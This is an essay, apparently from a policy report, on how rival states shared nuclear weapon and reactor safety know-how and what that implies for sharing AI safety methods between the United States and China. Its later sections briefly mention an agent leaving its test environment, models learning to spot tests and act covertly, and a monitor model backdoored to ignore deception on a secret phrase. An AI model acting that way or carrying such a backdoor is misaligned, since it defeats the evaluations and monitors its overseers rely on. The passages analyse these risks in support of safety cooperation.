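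A country may fear that a safety device from a rival contains a hidden backdoor. If the United States gave Pakistan a sealed electronic lock, a Pakistani engineer could open it but might not be able to rule out that a component responds to a secret signal. She would be safer building the lock herself from an American explanation. The explanation would be enough for a simple lock, but she would have questions about how to fit an advanced one to her own warhead. Each of her questions would give the Americans information about a weapon they might one day want to find or disable. After years of working together on less sensitive problems, both sides have a better idea of what they can ask and whether the answers are honest.

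The Soviet case shows that bitter rivals can share a safety method when it is simple. According to RAND, earlier contacts with the Soviet Union made the coded locks possible, but by Ding's account a simple lock needed very little contact.

Russia is weaker evidence that contact made the difference, because other things about the case favoured sharing too. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave Washington an unusually strong reason to worry about loose warheads. The United States also probably gave away a smaller advantage (*L* in the earlier comparison for publishing) by sharing with Russia than it would have by sharing with China. Hecker notes that the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so the Americans could deal with Russian scientists as equals, while the Chinese clearly had more to learn. Contact also depends on politics, since scientists can't build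 trust through visits that their governments forbid. These explanations are hard to separate because only one of the four cases was a successful transfer of complex technology.

### The American and Chinese weapon laboratories

Hecker's account adds a good deal to Ding's case study of China. Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times, so he knows the history well, but he is defending a programme he helped to create.

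The first Chinese request for PALs that he describes came in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked him for help with the locks. Agnew took the request to Washington. By his account, the Department of Energy refused because the Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. That was a weak reason in China's case, because the ban on assistance is meant to keep weapons from spreading to new countries. The treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested a bomb before 1967.

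Both sides used the visits to learn about each other's weapons. Agnew brought rock samples home from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990 worked in intelligence, and their hosts apparently knew it. Yanliang Pan wrote in *The Foreign Service Journal* in 2026 that information about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

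In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", so if the explosive went off at a single spot, for example because a bullet hit it, it could cause a nuclear explosion. They apparently also lacked fire-resistant explosives. The paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

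That October he visited China's main weapon laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang. His hosts wanted to work with the Americans on weapon safety, and he recommended that the American government agree. He wanted to begin with basic science to build trust, but the State Department allowed only work on nonproliferation and on guarding nuclear material, and officials from six parts of the government oversaw the contacts. As a result, the American scientists lost many of their ties with Chinese weapon designers. The programme's main achievement was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to guard and track nuclear material. Los Alamos hoped that this kind of work would eventually create enough trust to discuss weapon safety.

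In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October that year the committee widened its inquiry to include the nuclear laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most modern American weapons.

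In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling restricted data but not with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the Cox committee also accused China of using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence. China's weapon scientists then broke off direct contact with the American laboratories.

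The damage to trust outlasted the scandal. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. But the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapon research insisted on a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The general refused to compromise, partly because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and now thought their country's most honoured weapon scientists were thieves. No American administration signed the letter.

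Work on guarding nuclear material continued through Chinese civilian institutes. Stanford University also ran workshops with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. According to Brandt and Hecker, the organisers largely avoided disputes over intellectual property by discussing what a security system had to protect against and leaving each country to build its own. Unofficial meetings still take place. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, held one near Beijing in July 2026. However, it says competition between the United States and China has derailed official work on nuclear security.

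### The case against the exchanges

The critics were right that China had stolen nuclear secrets. In 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on several modern American warheads, and that this had probably sped up its weapon programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate study of the scientific contacts, because they might be valuable for safety. Hecker adds that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

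Concern about theft extends well beyond the weapon laboratories to the civilian nuclear industry. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology. Pan, who favours cooperation, describes some of the evidence. The US Justice Department said that Chinese hackers had broken into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal sale of technology to China. In 2016 American prosecutors charged a Chinese state-owned company with acquiring nuclear know-how illegally. Officials also feared that China would use civilian reactor technology in naval vessels, and in 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) links such fears to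 "military-civil fusion", China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together.

Critics could reasonably argue that the visits taught China something more valuable than a stolen design, and this may be their best argument. It draws on Hecker's own view that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular American designs than in how American laboratories worked, since knowing how to run a research institution could stay useful forever, unlike a design. China's weapon laboratory has since rebuilt itself largely on the American model, and the country may now have 600 nuclear weapons.

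Warhead safety was also hard to separate from military strength. China's last nuclear tests, in the 1990s, helped produce warheads that were safer, smaller and lighter, which made it easier to put several on one missile. American help with safe warhead design could therefore have had a capability spillover, in addition to the danger of risk compensation.

Ending the exchanges did little to slow China down. Chinese scientists could learn the American approach from open publications or at American universities. China's weapon laboratory also continued to work with Russian weapon laboratories, mostly on science useful for weapons and much less on security. The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme, along with any chance to discuss weapon safety. The evidence of theft was a good reason to control carefully what the laboratories discussed, but a weaker reason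 to end the discussions, because nobody has shown that the secrets leaked through the exchanges.

### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

Operators of civilian nuclear power plants went much further. In May 1989, before the Cold War was over, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *Our history* says the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended any illusion that operators could deal with safety inside their own companies or countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that 150 authorities running plants in 31 countries had gathered in Moscow to sign WANO's charter. They wanted to exchange information faster, share a database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact.

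WANO's founders had a model to work from. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* explains that American operators had set up a similar institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Both organisations were responses to a disaster, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI developers will set up a similar one before a disaster happens.

WANO's main way of sharing experience is peer review, according to World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, though it also publishes guidance for its members. In a peer review, staff from other companies' plants visit a plant and advise its operators. The first took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and WANO (2003) announced the 200th, at the South Ukraine plant. WANO also puts members in touch with each other. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* gives the example of a plant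 that needs to replace its steam generators. WANO can find it someone who has already done the job and can explain what went wrong.

The reviews depend on confidentiality, because a plant manager is more likely to admit a near miss to visiting engineers than in a public report. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the reviews are. Tom Mitchell, chairman for six years from 2019, told World Nuclear News that the industry had stayed united through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, in which soldiers occupied a nuclear plant. He was praising his own organisation, but it has in fact kept its regional centre in Moscow, along with those in Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo, and has been setting up a fifth in Shanghai.

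Governments also shared knowledge about reactors by hosting foreign specialists. From 1981 the United States helped China create a nuclear safety regulator almost from scratch. According to Pan, Chinese specialists spent months or years at the American regulator and the national laboratories, then brought American practices home and rose to senior posts. Schmidt Sciences quotes Ding as saying that China has a remarkable safety record in nuclear power and often leads the world on such measures. New Paradigms Forum, however, warns that the industry has grown faster than Chinese regulators can manage. Neither source measures how much the foreign help contributed.

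Reactor operators can share safety lessons more easily than AI companies could. A plant in Ohio doesn't compete for customers with one in Guangdong, so its engineers lose little by explaining how they avoided an accident. OpenAI and Alibaba do compete, and their safety staff know things that would help a competitor's product. The World Association of Nuclear Operators is therefore a better model for sharing lessons from running AI systems, such as how a company noticed that an agent had left its test environment, than for sharing new training methods.

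### Which AI safety methods need more than a paper

Publication alone should be enough for safety methods that resemble a simple coded lock. One example is a rule that an AI agent can't delete a database or send money until a person approves. A foreign developer can read about the rule and write its own version the same day, without using any foreign code. Other methods resemble the advanced devices, because developers have to fit them to a particular model. The table gives some examples. The comparisons are inferences from how the methods work, since Ding studied only nuclear technology.

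| AI safety method | Closest nuclear equivalent | What a rival needs besides the publication |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve an agent's irreversible actions | Simple coded lock | Almost nothing |
| Not rewarding or punishing a model for its written reasoning | Simple coded lock | Checks that catch mistakes in its own training |
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Fire-resistant explosive, which designers have to choose early | Tests on its own data, before training |
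| A lie detector that reads a model's activations | Environmental sensing device | Adjustment to its own model, perhaps with help from the inventors |
| Training a model not to act covertly | Stronglinks and weaklinks | Access to the whole training process, and tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests |

The second row shows that even a simple idea can be hard to carry out, since OpenAI knew the risk of grading a model's reasoning and still did so by accident. A Chinese laboratory that read the Apollo Research and OpenAI paper in the last row could try the same training on its own model, but it might have trouble telling whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to spot the tests.

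The fear of backdoors also applies to AI, especially to model weights. Suppose an American company offers a Chinese one a small model that monitors AI agents for signs of deception. The Chinese company can run the model, but it has no reliable way to tell from the weights whether a secret phrase would make the monitor ignore deception. Source code is easier to inspect, but publishing a method is safer still when the recipient can implement it itself.

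AI safety research is probably easier to share than the nuclear comparison suggests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment on it, whereas no country could obtain a rival's warhead to practise on. An American researcher can publish a lie detector with code that runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and a laboratory in Shanghai can repeat every step. The code provides some of the know-how that a nuclear engineer would have had to explain in person. American and Chinese AI researchers also meet at conferences and have written tens of thousands of papers together, while the weapon scientists had to start with a handful of official visits.

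In other ways, sharing safety methods is harder with AI. A PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but training on human feedback made language models far more useful. Engineers could test a PAL thoroughly and then rely on it for years. An AI safety method may stop working on the next model, so a rival that got help once may need it again a few months later. A PAL only has to keep people out, while a method for controlling an advanced AI system may have to work against the system itself.

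A government that wants a rival to use one of the harder methods should therefore expect to let its own researchers help. They could work on an open-weight model and begin with problems that neither government considers sensitive. Export law may require a licence for this help even when it doesn't require one for the paper.

The history of the weapon laboratories also suggests that governments should settle the politics early. The American side of the exchanges relied on a few sympathetic officials, and its strongest supporter at the Department of Energy left in 1997, two years before the scandal broke. When China later asked for a statement that the work had been legal and useful to both countries, it was too late to get one. Two governments that start exchanging AI safety methods could state in writing at the beginning that the work is legal and useful to both, and list what their researchers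 may discuss.
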